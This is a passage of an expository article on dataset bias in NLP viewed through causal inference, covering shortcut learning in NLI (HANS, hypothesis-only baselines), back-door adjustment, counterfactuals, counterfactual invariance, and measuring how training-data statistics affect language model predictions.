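# Dataset bias as a causal variable: interventions and counterfactuals applied to training data

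## What is dataset bias, and what do causal tools add?

In machine learning, dataset bias is a pattern that predicts the correct answer within a dataset without determining it. Models readily learn such patterns, then make mistakes on new data where the pattern is missing or reversed. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have documented many cases since the late 2010s. Some researchers now approach the problem with causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would happen if someone changed something.

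Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, point out that in many collections of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the word "not" appears mostly in negative reviews. Suppose that 90 of every 100 reviews containing "not" are negative. A model that has learned to answer "negative" whenever a review contains the word will be right on 90 of them. On another site, people often write "you will not regret it" and "not a dull minute", so 90 of every 100 reviews containing "not" are positive. There the same model will be right only 10 times in 100, which is worse than random guessing. The English is the same on both sites, so the model fails only because the reviewers' habits differ.

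Y is the label, X is the text, and B is the biased feature, a property of the text that predicts the label in one dataset but does not determine it. In this example, B=1 if the review contains "not" and B=0 otherwise. The correlation between B and Y is spurious, meaning that it does not come from the feature's role in the task and may vanish or reverse in other data.

Models pick up these links because training adjusts their internal numbers, called parameters, until their outputs match the labels of the training examples as closely as possible. A model can therefore come to rely on any feature that reduces the error. Large language models are first trained at length on an enormous body of general text (pre-training), and then usually more briefly on a smaller set made for some purpose (fine-tuning). Researchers commonly test the result on examples held back from the same collection. This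 in-distribution test has the same biases as the training set, so a model that relies on a shortcut also scores well on it. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different source. This may be another dataset for the same task, which Sun and colleagues call a transfer test, or a challenge test, whose makers deliberately removed the bias.

### Two cases from language inference

The best-documented examples of dataset bias come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). For the two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

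McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a word-overlap shortcut in which a model answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. The shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". They counted 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training set that support the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation and still keep the one about overlap.

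McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 template-generated pairs. Every pair fits the overlap shortcut, but the right answer for half of them is "non-entailment". They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, then a leading language model, which scored about 84% on MNLI's own test. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the four models mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored about the same on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so the difficulty of the sentences does not explain why the models' errors were so uneven. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, increasing its size by about 8%, nearly all the models did very well, which suggests that the training data caused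 most of the failures.

A model can also label many examples correctly without reading the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly and about 53% of MNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also used only the hypotheses. They reached 69% on SNLI and beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten datasets.

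Gururangan and colleagues trace these clues to shortcuts crowd workers take. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so "nobody", "never" and "nothing" mark contradictions. Another is to write that the people are sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For a neutral hypothesis, a worker can add a purpose that the premise leaves open, such as "to catch a stick", a phrase from the example in the SNLI guidelines. These shortcuts don't make any single label wrong, but they skew the distribution of examples and inflate scores. The strongest of the three models they retested got 93.4% on the SNLI items whose labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone and 72.7% on the rest.

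Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove this bias. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Classifiers that saw only the resulting hypotheses reached 86–96% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

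Current large language models can use MNLI's cues, but they can also draw the inference when the best-known cues are absent, and an ordinary MNLI score does not show which a model has done. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight models on new NLI pairs that none could have seen in training, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 without its best-known cues. With all nouns deleted, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the cue-free ones. When the function words were deleted instead, including negations, all seven models tested kept a larger share on the cue-free pairs. On the intact cue-free pairs, the models scored 93–98%. Smaller models fine-tuned on MNLI still fall short on HANS. Sun and colleagues' Llama 3.1-8B, after ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture that included 10,000 MNLI pairs, got 84.3% on MNLI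 and 69.4% on HANS.

A correlation in the data also does not prove that a model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model edit suspicious patterns out of texts while keeping the label, then measured whether a classifier's prediction moved. One pattern in MNLI, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, raised the odds of contradiction tenfold, yet removing it had no reliable effect on BERT or its successor RoBERTa. On two sets of film reviews, none of the 13 word features they could test mattered. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the language model may have replaced a deleted word of praise with another. The "not" example shows how a bias can do harm, but whether it harms a particular sentiment model has to be measured. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations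 in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) likewise found that stronger spurious correlations in fine-tuning data often, but not always, degrade a model.

### Bias and prejudice

In everyday speech, "bias" means unfairness towards a group of people. The statistical sense is wider because it includes patterns that harm no group, such as a link between the word "not" and a label. It is also narrower because it excludes prejudice that is unrelated to the label. Both senses apply when the biased feature is a mention of a social group. In CivilComments, a large set of online comments that annotators marked as toxic or not, words for certain identities go together with toxicity, so a model may classify a comment as toxic only because it mentions a group. Ravuru and Srivastava's method found ten predictive patterns there, six of which contained such words. BERT's average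 accuracy on the test comments was 92.6%, but its accuracy in the worst of the 16 combinations of label and identity was 59.0%.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

The claim that a feature predicts the label without determining it is causal, so no statistic of the dataset can establish it. "Dreadful" and "not" both predict a negative review, but word counts do not show whether either word determines the label. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates the general problem with medicine. A doctor cannot tell from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Answering that requires assumptions about what causes what.

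A causal graph represents causal assumptions as a diagram. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out any direct effect. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and a background term for everything outside the graph.

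*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which a research centre trains a classifier to read diagnoses from several hospitals' patient records. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, and the classifier comes to rely on formatting. Its accuracy drops at a new hospital. Let Y=1 if the patient has the condition, let B=1 if the record opens with a standard header, and let W be the hospital. The causal graph has two arrows, W → B and W → Y. W is a confounder, a common cause that makes B and Y correlate although neither causes the other.

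Some invented numbers make the consequence visible. There are 1,000 records, half from a specialist hospital and half from a general one.

| Hospital (W) | Header (B) | Records | With the condition (Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | present | 300 | 240 |
| Specialist | absent | 200 | 160 |
| General | present | 100 | 20 |
| General | absent | 400 | 80 |

Within each hospital, the header does not help predict the condition. The condition affects 80% of specialist patients and 20% of general patients, whether or not their records have a header. When the records are pooled, however, the header becomes predictive. Of the 400 records with a header, 260 belong to patients with the condition, so P(Y=1 | B=1) = 0.65. Without a header, the figure is 240 out of 600, or 0.40. A classifier given the header but not the hospital will learn this difference.

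P(Y=1 | B=1) describes the records that happen to have a header. Pearl writes P(Y=1 | do(B=1)) for something else, the share of patients with the condition if somebody put a header on every record. In the model, do(B=1) deletes the equation for B and writes B=1 in its place. In the graph it removes the arrow from W to B, and everything else stays as it was. The mix of hospitals, P(W), is therefore unchanged, and so is the way Y depends on its causes. This gives the backdoor adjustment formula:

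P(Y=1 | do(B=1)) = Σ_w P(Y=1 | B=1, W=w) · P(W=w)

With the numbers from the table:

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.50

The same sum for do(B=0) is also 0.50, so adding or deleting headers doesn't change anyone's diagnosis. The ordinary conditional probability has the same form but uses the weights P(W=w | B=1) instead of P(W=w), and this difference accounts for all of the spurious correlation. Three quarters of the records with headers come from the specialist hospital, so the conditional probability is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65.

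The back-door formula is named for the path B ← W → Y, which enters B through an arrow pointing into it. The formula holds for any set of variables that blocks all such paths and includes no variable that B affects. However, it relies on the graph being correct, and researchers have proposed rival graphs for dataset bias, some with no common cause. Changing a training set also usually gives B a new distribution across the examples, whereas do(B=1) sets B to the same value for all of them.

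### Counterfactuals

An intervention concerns a population. A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened: this reviewer wrote "not", so how would this same review have read without it? Pearl computes the answer in three steps, and slides from a later talk, Pearl (2014), work them through for a student named Joe. The model of Joe's exam score is

score = 0.7 × treatment + 0.4 × study time + background

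and Joe's observed values are 0.5 for treatment, 1.0 for study time and 1.9 for the score. What would he have scored with twice the study time?

1. Infer the background from what happened: 1.9 − 0.35 − 0.40 = 1.15. This is whatever else makes Joe's score what it is.
2. Change the variable: set study time to 2.0 and drop the equation that normally produces it.
3. Recompute with Joe's own background: 0.35 + 0.80 + 1.15 = 2.30.

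An intervention skips the first step. If treatment and background average zero over all students, then setting everyone's study time to 2.0 gives a mean class score of 0.80, from which we can infer little about Joe.

The first step is also why a counterfactual requires more knowledge than an intervention. In an experiment where a coin decides whether each reviewer must use a negation, half of the reviews in each group might turn out ironic. This could happen because half of all reviewers are ironic whatever the instructions, or because half are ironic only when they must use a negation and the other half only when they must not. Both explanations predict the same experimental result, but an ironic review with a negation would still have been ironic without it only under the first. Running the experiment on more reviewers would not show which explanation is right, because nobody can observe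 the same reviewer writing the same review under both conditions. Feder and colleagues call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

For texts, the object of interest is the counterfactual text X(b), which the author would have written if B had been b and everything B does not cause had stayed the same. In the hospital case, Feder and colleagues want the record the physician would have written at another site about a patient with the same diagnosis. The background here is everything else that shaped the wording, and an analyst can infer it only from the one text that exists.

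### When data can give the answer

A causal quantity is identifiable if it can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions, so that more data would settle its value. If the hospital column is removed from the table and nobody knows whether headers cause illness, the remaining counts fit a graph in which W is a hidden common cause and P(Y=1 | do(B=1)) is 0.50. They fit a second graph equally well, in which the header itself acts on the patient and that probability is 0.65. A million more records of the same kind would give 0.65 and 0.40 to several decimal places but would not show which graph is correct. Medical knowledge rules out the second graph. In the irony experiment, even perfect randomisation leaves the counterfactual unidentified.

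Identification by adjustment also requires positivity, which means that every combination of values being compared has a non-zero probability. In the hospital example, P(B=b | W=w) must be greater than 0 for both values of B at both hospitals. If the general hospital never used headers, the formula would include the share of patients with the condition among that hospital's records with headers, which is zero divided by zero. Small probabilities satisfy the condition but can still make the estimate unreliable, because it then depends on very few cases.

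Researchers sometimes break positivity on purpose to ensure that a model learns a shortcut. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews, filtered so that every review mentioning the ambiance is positive and every other review is negative. A model trained on them learns to predict "positive" when a review mentions the ambiance. The reviews that could correct it, such as a complaint about the ambiance or praise for the food alone, are all in the test set, so nothing in the training set shows whether the label depends on the mention of ambiance or the reviewer's opinion.

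## Is dataset bias a confounder?

The hospital records and the restaurant reviews both contain a spurious correlation, but only the hospital records contain a confounder, the type of hospital. The correlation in the restaurant reviews comes from the researchers' filtering, not from a common cause. Papers on dataset bias use the word "confounder" for both situations, and sometimes for the biased feature itself. The distinction matters because the right remedy depends on the causal graph, and the wrong one can make a model rely on B more than before.

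### What papers call a confounder

*CausalAPM* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) uses "confounders" to mean the annotators' practices. Its causal graph for tasks such as NLI has a node for these "confounders introduced during the dataset construction". Nobody recorded the practices, so the adjustment formula sums over a different variable, "literal information". The training procedure measures this as the number of words two sentences share, divided by the length of the longer one. The paper therefore adjusts for word overlap, which is B, rather than for the practices it calls confounders.

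In *Interventional Training for Out-Of-Distribution Natural Language Understanding* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), the confounder C is often unobserved and has several components. The causal graph has arrows from C to both the text X and the label Y, and from X to Y. The paper gives two examples of C for NLI. One is the crowd worker's experience, which comes before the text and could influence both the text and the label. The other is word overlap, which is computed from the text and so cannot cause it. Using word overlap as C breaks the back-door formula.

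The formula averages over the values of C, here high and low overlap. For a sentence pair with high overlap, one term is the probability of the label given that same pair and low overlap. A pair cannot have both high and low overlap, so positivity fails and more data will not help. Yu and colleagues note that overlap is only an illustration. Their training method searches for unknown groupings in the data, so this error in the example does not undermine its results.

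In *Deconfounded Image Captioning*, Yang, Zhang and Cai (2020) identify the pre-training dataset as the confounder. A captioning system usually takes its image features from a network already trained on a large collection of pictures. If most of the apples in the data are red, the system may describe a green apple as red. The pre-training data is a common cause of the features and the caption in the sense that different data would have changed both. But any one system has only one pre-training set, which is the same for every image and so cannot explain why B and Y vary together from image to image. The back-door formula in the paper therefore sums over visual concepts such as "apple" and "banana". The network extracts these from the image, so the difficulty with word overlap applies here too.

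### A feature, a common cause and a selection rule

B is a property of the text. U is a common cause of B and Y that lies outside the text. S is the selection rule that determines which examples enter the dataset, with S=1 for those that do.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give an example of a common cause from a shopping site. Y is whether readers vote a review helpful, and B is whether the review is positive. Perhaps people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and people who buy books also click "helpful" more readily. Product type is then U, and the graph is B ← U → Y. Adjusting for product type would remove the spurious correlation, just as adjusting for the hospital did.

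Their example of selection is a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Y is whether the film is good and B is its genre. Suppose a site lists 200 horror films and 200 romantic comedies, and half of each are good. 80 good and 20 bad horror films reach 100 reviews, as do 80 good and 80 bad romantic comedies. In the dataset, 80% of the horror films are good but only 50% of the romantic comedies are, although genre and quality are unrelated across the whole site. The graph is B → S ← Y, where S is inclusion in the dataset. There is no common cause to adjust for, and an analyst who wants to undo the correlation has to know how the films were selected.

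The crowd-written NLI datasets fit neither graph well. Workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, so the label influenced the use of negation, and the arrow runs from Y to B. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) call this a label-generated feature in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. The workers' habits affected how much more often they used negation in contradictions, but not the label, because every worker had to write all three kinds of hypothesis. The annotation practice that Gao and colleagues call a confounder is therefore not one for the best-known bias in NLP. It could be a confounder in a dataset whose workers chose the labels themselves, if inexperienced workers both wrote simpler sentences and preferred "entailment".

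### Selection in pre-training data

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Fairness*, argue that selection also explains social stereotypes in the text used for pre-training. In their account, text that pairs "CEO" with men and "secretary" with women is more likely to be included, so gender and occupation correlate even though they have no direct causal link or common cause. They model this on Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated diseases correlate among hospital patients because people without symptoms of either disease are not in hospital. Their causal graph of the training data links a selection variable S to the social category, the people a text mentions and the situation it describes.

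It is less clear what population the collection was selected from. Li and colleagues describe an "imaginary" body of text that is ideally diverse and free of historical discrimination, but nobody ever drew a sample from it. Real writers also describe a world in which most secretaries have been women, and some of the causes of that fact may well influence both gender and occupation in a text. Whether the correlation counts as selection therefore depends on the population that an analyst compares the data with. The imaginary text is a reasonable choice for someone who wants a model without stereotypes, but that choice is based on the analyst's goals and cannot be confirmed from the data.

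Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about occupations. It was 15.5 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype. The gap fell to 2.2 points with a prompt that first had the model judge a gender-free version of the sentence and also told it that men and women were equally common in both jobs. This is good evidence that the prompt works, but it doesn't settle whether dataset bias is a confounder, because the same prompt might work equally well if the correlation between gender and occupation came from a common cause.

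### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues start from a common way of testing models, which is to change something irrelevant in a text and see whether the prediction moves. Let f be the model and X(b) the counterfactual text for B=b. They call f counterfactually invariant to B if

f(X(b)) = f(X(b′)) for all values b and b′,

except perhaps in cases with a total probability of zero. The definition concerns the model's prediction. Whether the true label would stay the same is a separate question, and the answer depends on the task.

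One analysis includes the task by dividing the text into three parts according to what causes what. The parts need not be separate words, and no one has to be able to identify them.

- The B-free part is whatever B does not influence.
- The Y-free part has no causal link with the label, though B may influence it.
- The shared part has causal links with both. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review, and the extra detail may make it more helpful.

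Predicting helpfulness is a causal task, because readers vote after reading and so the text brings about the label. Predicting a film's star rating from a review is an anti-causal task, because the reviewer's opinion brings about the text. A model that is invariant to B can use only the B-free part. Veitch and colleagues use this to derive conditions that ordinary data can check, provided that someone has recorded B:

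| Task | Why B and Y correlate | What every invariant model satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Common cause or selection | f(X) is independent of B among examples with the same label |
| Causal | Common cause, no selection | f(X) is independent of B overall |
| Causal | Selection, no common cause, purely spurious link | f(X) is independent of B among examples with the same label |

The conditions follow from two rules about causal graphs. A chain (A → M → C) or a common cause (A ← M → C) makes its two ends correlate, and holding the middle variable fixed removes that correlation. The ends of a collider (A → M ← C) are uncorrelated until someone holds the middle variable fixed, as the film site did by keeping only films with enough reviews.

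In the anti-causal task, the reviewer's opinion, Y, produces the part of a film review that genre, B, does not affect. Genre is connected to that part only through Y, so the two are independent among reviews with the same rating but correlated across the whole dataset. If most of the horror films are good, their reviews contain more praise, and even a model that ignores genre will give them more positive predictions. Those predictions are correct, so penalizing the model for them would be a mistake.

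In the helpfulness task with a common cause, the path is B-free part → Y ← U → B. The label is a collider, so the B-free part and B are independent unless the label is held fixed. They correlate among reviews that readers found helpful. Book reviews need less substance to be voted helpful, because book buyers vote readily, and they are more often positive. The positive reviews in this group therefore contain less substance on average. An ideal model would show this difference among reviews with the same label, and should not be penalized for it.

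In a causal task, selection creates the route B-free part → Y → S ← B. Every example in the dataset has S=1, which holds the collider S fixed and connects B with the B-free part. Holding Y fixed removes this connection only if B and Y have no common cause, because otherwise it would open the route through that cause. The link must also be "purely spurious", meaning that the rest of the text adds nothing about the label once the B-free part and B are known. Otherwise B would also influence Y through the shared part, and Y would be a collider on that route.

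A model can't usually satisfy both kinds of independence and still be useful. Suppose that Y and f(X) are both 0 or 1, and write q₁ and q₀ for the share of positive predictions among examples with Y=1 and Y=0. If f(X) is independent of B within each label, then

P(f(X)=1 | B=b) = q₀ + (q₁ − q₀) · P(Y=1 | B=b)

When B and Y correlate, the last factor differs between B=0 and B=1, so the left side is the same for both only if q₁ = q₀. In that case, the predictions are independent of the label. A perfect model has q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0, so it satisfies the within-label condition but fails the overall one.

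In fairness research, where B is a protected attribute such as sex, overall independence is called demographic parity and within-label independence is called equalized odds. Researchers have long known that the two usually conflict. The theorem shows that counterfactual fairness, the requirement that the decision would be the same if the person's sex were different, implies one or the other, depending on the causal graph.

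Within-label independence protects a model when the correlation changes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for data from several sources, restates the theorem with B as the source and derives this result. If the condition holds, the distribution of predictions depends only on how the model classifies examples with each label and how common each label is. It doesn't depend on the correlation between source and label, so the error rate won't change on a new dataset with a different correlation but the same mix of labels.

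### Passing the test is not enough

The conditions in the table are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. One reason is that a model's predictions can satisfy an independence condition across a group of texts and still change for individual texts when B is changed. Veitch and colleagues also mention less common failures, such as values of B that never occur in the training data and unlisted common causes of B and the text.

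*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how far independence from B can be from counterfactual invariance, using an example with binary variables where B shares no causes with the others. The example has the same structure as the irony experiment. If a sentiment model predicts "positive" for half of the reviews with "not" and half of those without it, its predictions are independent of B, but adding or removing the word might change none of them or all of them.

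More generally, let p₀ be the share of negative predictions when B=0 and p₁ the share when B=1. The proportion of texts whose prediction would stay the same if B changed can lie anywhere from |1 − p₀ − p₁| to 1 − |p₀ − p₁|. Independence means p₀ = p₁, which raises the upper limit to 100% but doesn't necessarily raise the lower one. If both shares are 0.5, the lower limit is zero. Fawkes and Evans prove that in more complicated graphs, too, no set of independence conditions puts any bound on how often the prediction would stay the same.

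They also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only functions exactly invariant to B are those that use no variable B affects. The exceptions require effects to cancel exactly. If B affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant. For example, a writer's dialect may affect every sentence of a text, in which case a classifier that is exactly invariant to dialect has to give all texts the same label.

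These results concern what independence guarantees, but training for independence can still help in practice. Veitch and colleagues took Amazon reviews and added a meaningless suffix to common words such as "the" whenever an artificial variable B was 1, with B disagreeing with the label in 70% of cases. They fine-tuned BERT with a penalty on the difference between its output distributions for B=0 and B=1 within each label. Because they had added the suffixes themselves, they could produce the true counterfactual of every review, and only 1.4% of predicted labels flipped between the two versions. This is an easy case because the suffix leaves most of the text unaffected by B.

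### Informative words and words that matter

Some researchers define spurious correlation without a causal graph. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, arguing that context can always reverse a word's meaning. In a good dataset, no single word would then be informative about the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares this definition with the causal one, which depends on whether changing the word would change the label.

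He uses a miniature language in which every sentence has a food, a verb phrase and an adjective phrase, as in "the pizza turned out to be delicious". A parameter controls how often pizza appears with praise and sushi with complaints. At one setting, 90% of the pizza sentences are positive. The word "pizza" is then highly informative about sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment of any sentence, which makes this a classic spurious correlation.

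A dataset can also be perfectly balanced for a word on which the label depends. Suppose half of the positive sentences contain "is delicious" and half "isn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones contain "is disappointing" and half "isn't delicious". "Is", "isn't", "delicious" and "disappointing" each occur as often in positive sentences as in negative ones, so no single word is informative about the sentiment. But replacing any of them with its opposite reverses the sentiment. Such balance is very rare, because "delicious" is informative in any collection where people use negation less than half the time, and nobody would call that a bias. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are spurious requires knowledge of the task.

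### The trouble with "not"

The word "not", the running example of a biased feature in film reviews, differs from "pizza". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe the difference using two of Pearl's probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in a text with both the feature and the label, changing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in a text with neither, adding the feature would produce the label.

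The name of a film's director has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency, while negation has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. For example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, but adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis does not reliably create one. In the causal graph, "Titanic" in a film review correlates with praise only through a common cause, for example because search engines return favourable reviews of famous films. "Not" has a direct arrow to the label and may also have a spurious link with it, in which case the observed correlation mixes the two.

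Joshi and colleagues argue that most of the biases studied in NLP, including word overlap, are of this mixed kind, and that models should not ignore such features. Erasing information about word overlap from RoBERTa's internal representations sharply reduced accuracy on the examples that contradict the shortcut, but erasing information about an artificial "!!" at the end of the hypothesis did little harm. Similarly, balancing the labels made a model treat texts with and without "!!" alike, but it did not make the model treat texts with high and low overlap alike.

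Their point also complicates the evidence from HANS. RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI, got 56.2% on the HANS pairs that have high overlap and no entailment, but 93.6% on such pairs from MNLI. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive and adverbs like "probably", so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar and not from the shortcut. A low HANS score still shows a failure to understand the sentences, but it does not measure reliance on overlap alone.

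Whether it is wrong to call "not" a biased feature that doesn't determine the label depends on what changing it means. Joshi and colleagues change only the word, which gives "The differential will grow". This sentence has a different label, and a model that didn't change its prediction would be wrong. Veitch and colleagues, who use MNLI in one experiment, treat the presence of a negation as a sign of whether the author intended to use one. An author who has to write a contradiction but decides against a negation writes something like "The differential will stay tiny". The label is the same, so the prediction should be too. Both are legitimate interventions on negation, but only the second matches the idea of a spurious feature.

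The causal direction of the task can also be unclear. Eisenstein points out that a labelling task can often be described as the label causing the text or the text causing the label, because the writer may have had the label in mind and the annotator has to read the text to assign it. The collection procedure settles the direction for MNLI, but not for many other datasets. Veitch and colleagues show that even with the right causal graph, an invariant model is not always the best one for new data, since it ignores the shared part of the text even if that part is informative everywhere.

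### What the wrong graph costs

"Confounder" is the right word when someone can name a variable that comes before the text and influences both B and the label, such as the hospital or the type of product. The word is loose when the correlation comes from filtering, or when the label led the author to include the feature. It is a mistake for a property of the text, such as word overlap. The loose usage may be harmless in an anti-causal task, where a common cause, a selection rule and an arrow from Y to B all lead to the same within-label condition. In a causal task, common causes and selection lead to different conditions. Mistaking one kind of task for the other also leads to a different condition.

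Veitch and colleagues trained models with each penalty to measure how much the choice matters. In one anti-causal task, BERT had to predict whether a product had the tag "Clothing", and B was the sentiment of the review. When they swapped positive and negative adjectives in the test reviews, the predictions changed less with the within-label penalty than with no penalty, and more with the overall penalty, which is right for a confounded causal task. On MNLI, the within-label penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst combination of label and negation and slightly lowered the average, while the overall penalty brought no improvement. In the confounded helpfulness task, the overall penalty helped most when the correlation changed.

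Data alone often can't show which graph is right. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no single independence condition works for every kind of link between B and Y. They also give statistical tests that can tell the links apart if the data comes from several sources, includes all the relevant features and has only one kind of link. The tests fail if the sources also differ in the features that determine the label. Text sources commonly differ in this way, as book reviews and clothing reviews do, so choosing the right graph requires knowing how the data was produced.

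When data come from several sources, researchers can also require invariance across sources instead of across values of B. The right condition again depends on the causal graph. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) derives a different condition for each of three graphs, and Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, argue that imposing the wrong condition can force a model to discard the information that determines the label. Their method tries to infer the graph during training by looking for the condition that a model can meet while still predicting well.

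Grunenwald and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the causal graph matters less than this suggests. They tested invariant risk minimization (IRM), which trains a model so that the same classifier is the best available for every source. They added shortcuts to book reviews, news articles and film plots in three ways, using a common cause, a selection rule or a direct effect of the label. Each time, the shortcut was stronger in one training source than in the other and reversed in the test data. On the reversed test, IRM beat ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points across all nine combinations of text type and shortcut, but it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data like the training set. They conclude that the origin of a shortcut matters less than whether its strength visibly varies between sources.

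The experiment's conditions favoured IRM, though. Most of the shortcuts were inserted words, only the last layer of a small language model was trainable, and every training set had two sources that differed in the way IRM needs. Grunenwald and colleagues also kept the mix of labels and the strength of the common cause's effect on the label the same in both sources. By their own analysis, IRM cannot find a reliable predictor if that effect varies. Finding out whether it varies requires asking what the common cause is, or whether there is one.

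## What does it mean to intervene on a dataset?

Researchers who study dataset bias apply the do-operator to three different things: the biased feature of a single text, the distribution of that feature across a dataset, and a statistic of the training data whose effect on the trained model they want to measure. Researchers often switch between these without saying so. Sun and colleagues, for example, use do(B=b) to mean rewriting individual texts, but their goal is a property of the whole dataset, and their evidence is the accuracy of models trained on it.

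| Target | Example | What someone can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature of one text | Rewrite a review so that it contains "not" | Whether a particular model's prediction depends on the word |
| The distribution of B | Rewrite 200 of 1,000 reviews so that "not" is equally common in both classes | Nothing yet, since the product is a new training set |
| A training-data statistic | Train one model on each version of the reviews and compare them | How much the statistic affects what a model learns |

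Intervening on a single text produces the counterfactual text X(b). When the intervention is on a training-data statistic, the cause is a property of the dataset, such as the number of sentences in which two names occur together, and the outcome is a model's behaviour. Anyone who claims to have debiased a model by changing its data is making this second kind of causal claim.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

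In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) asked whether language models complete factual sentences by relying on simple counts from their training text. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago" only because the two names appear together in many sentences. The direct test is to change the counts, retrain the model and compare the answers. They considered this impractical for large models, so they estimated the effect from existing models and their training text.

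They drew a causal graph by hand, with nodes for the facts, the ways of wording them, the counts, the training text and the model's prediction. Let T=1 if an object, such as a city or a company, is the one that most often shares a sentence with the subject. The back-door formula then gives

P(model names the object | do(T=t)) = Σ_c P(model names the object | T=t, count=c) · P(count=c)

where the count of shared sentences falls into one of five ranges. They compared each most frequent object with the runner-up for the same subject and the same sentence. For the browser Safari, "Apple" (269 shared sentences) is matched with "Google" (256).

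The most frequent object is often the correct answer, so a model that knows the facts could look like one that relies on counts. To tell these models apart, Elazar and colleagues wrote 194 sentence patterns for which the frequent object is probably wrong, such as "Safari was sold to" instead of "Safari is a product of".

When an object was the one that appeared most often with the subject, this raised the chance that BERT-base would name it by 18.5 percentage points. The effect was 19.8 points in BERT-large, 17.8 on average in 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points, and 14.0 to 16.5 in four sizes of ALBERT, a related model. In models with random weights, it was within half a point of zero. In a RoBERTa model trained for the study, the effect was only 5.8 points, and the model relied more on which object most often goes with a sentence pattern, whatever the subject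 (16.6 points). The effect of subject–object counts also varied widely by type of fact. Across the 25 BERTs, it was about zero for people's occupations and 57.7 points for manufacturers.

These are causal estimates only if the graph includes every common cause of the counts and the predictions, an assumption that Elazar and colleagues describe as strong and untestable. The ranges are also too coarse to hold the count fixed: Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany, and both numbers fall in the top range. If a model learned from explicit statements that Paris is the capital of France, but ignores the "not" in "Paris is not the capital of", it would predict "France", and the method would wrongly attribute that prediction to co-occurrence.

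### Retraining on altered data

Some developers now publish a model's training data along with snapshots taken during training, which makes the direct test practical on a small scale. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used the OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They went back to an early snapshot, altered some documents in the next stretch of training text, and resumed training with all the other documents in their original order. They then tested the model on facts that the original model had first got right at the end of that stretch.

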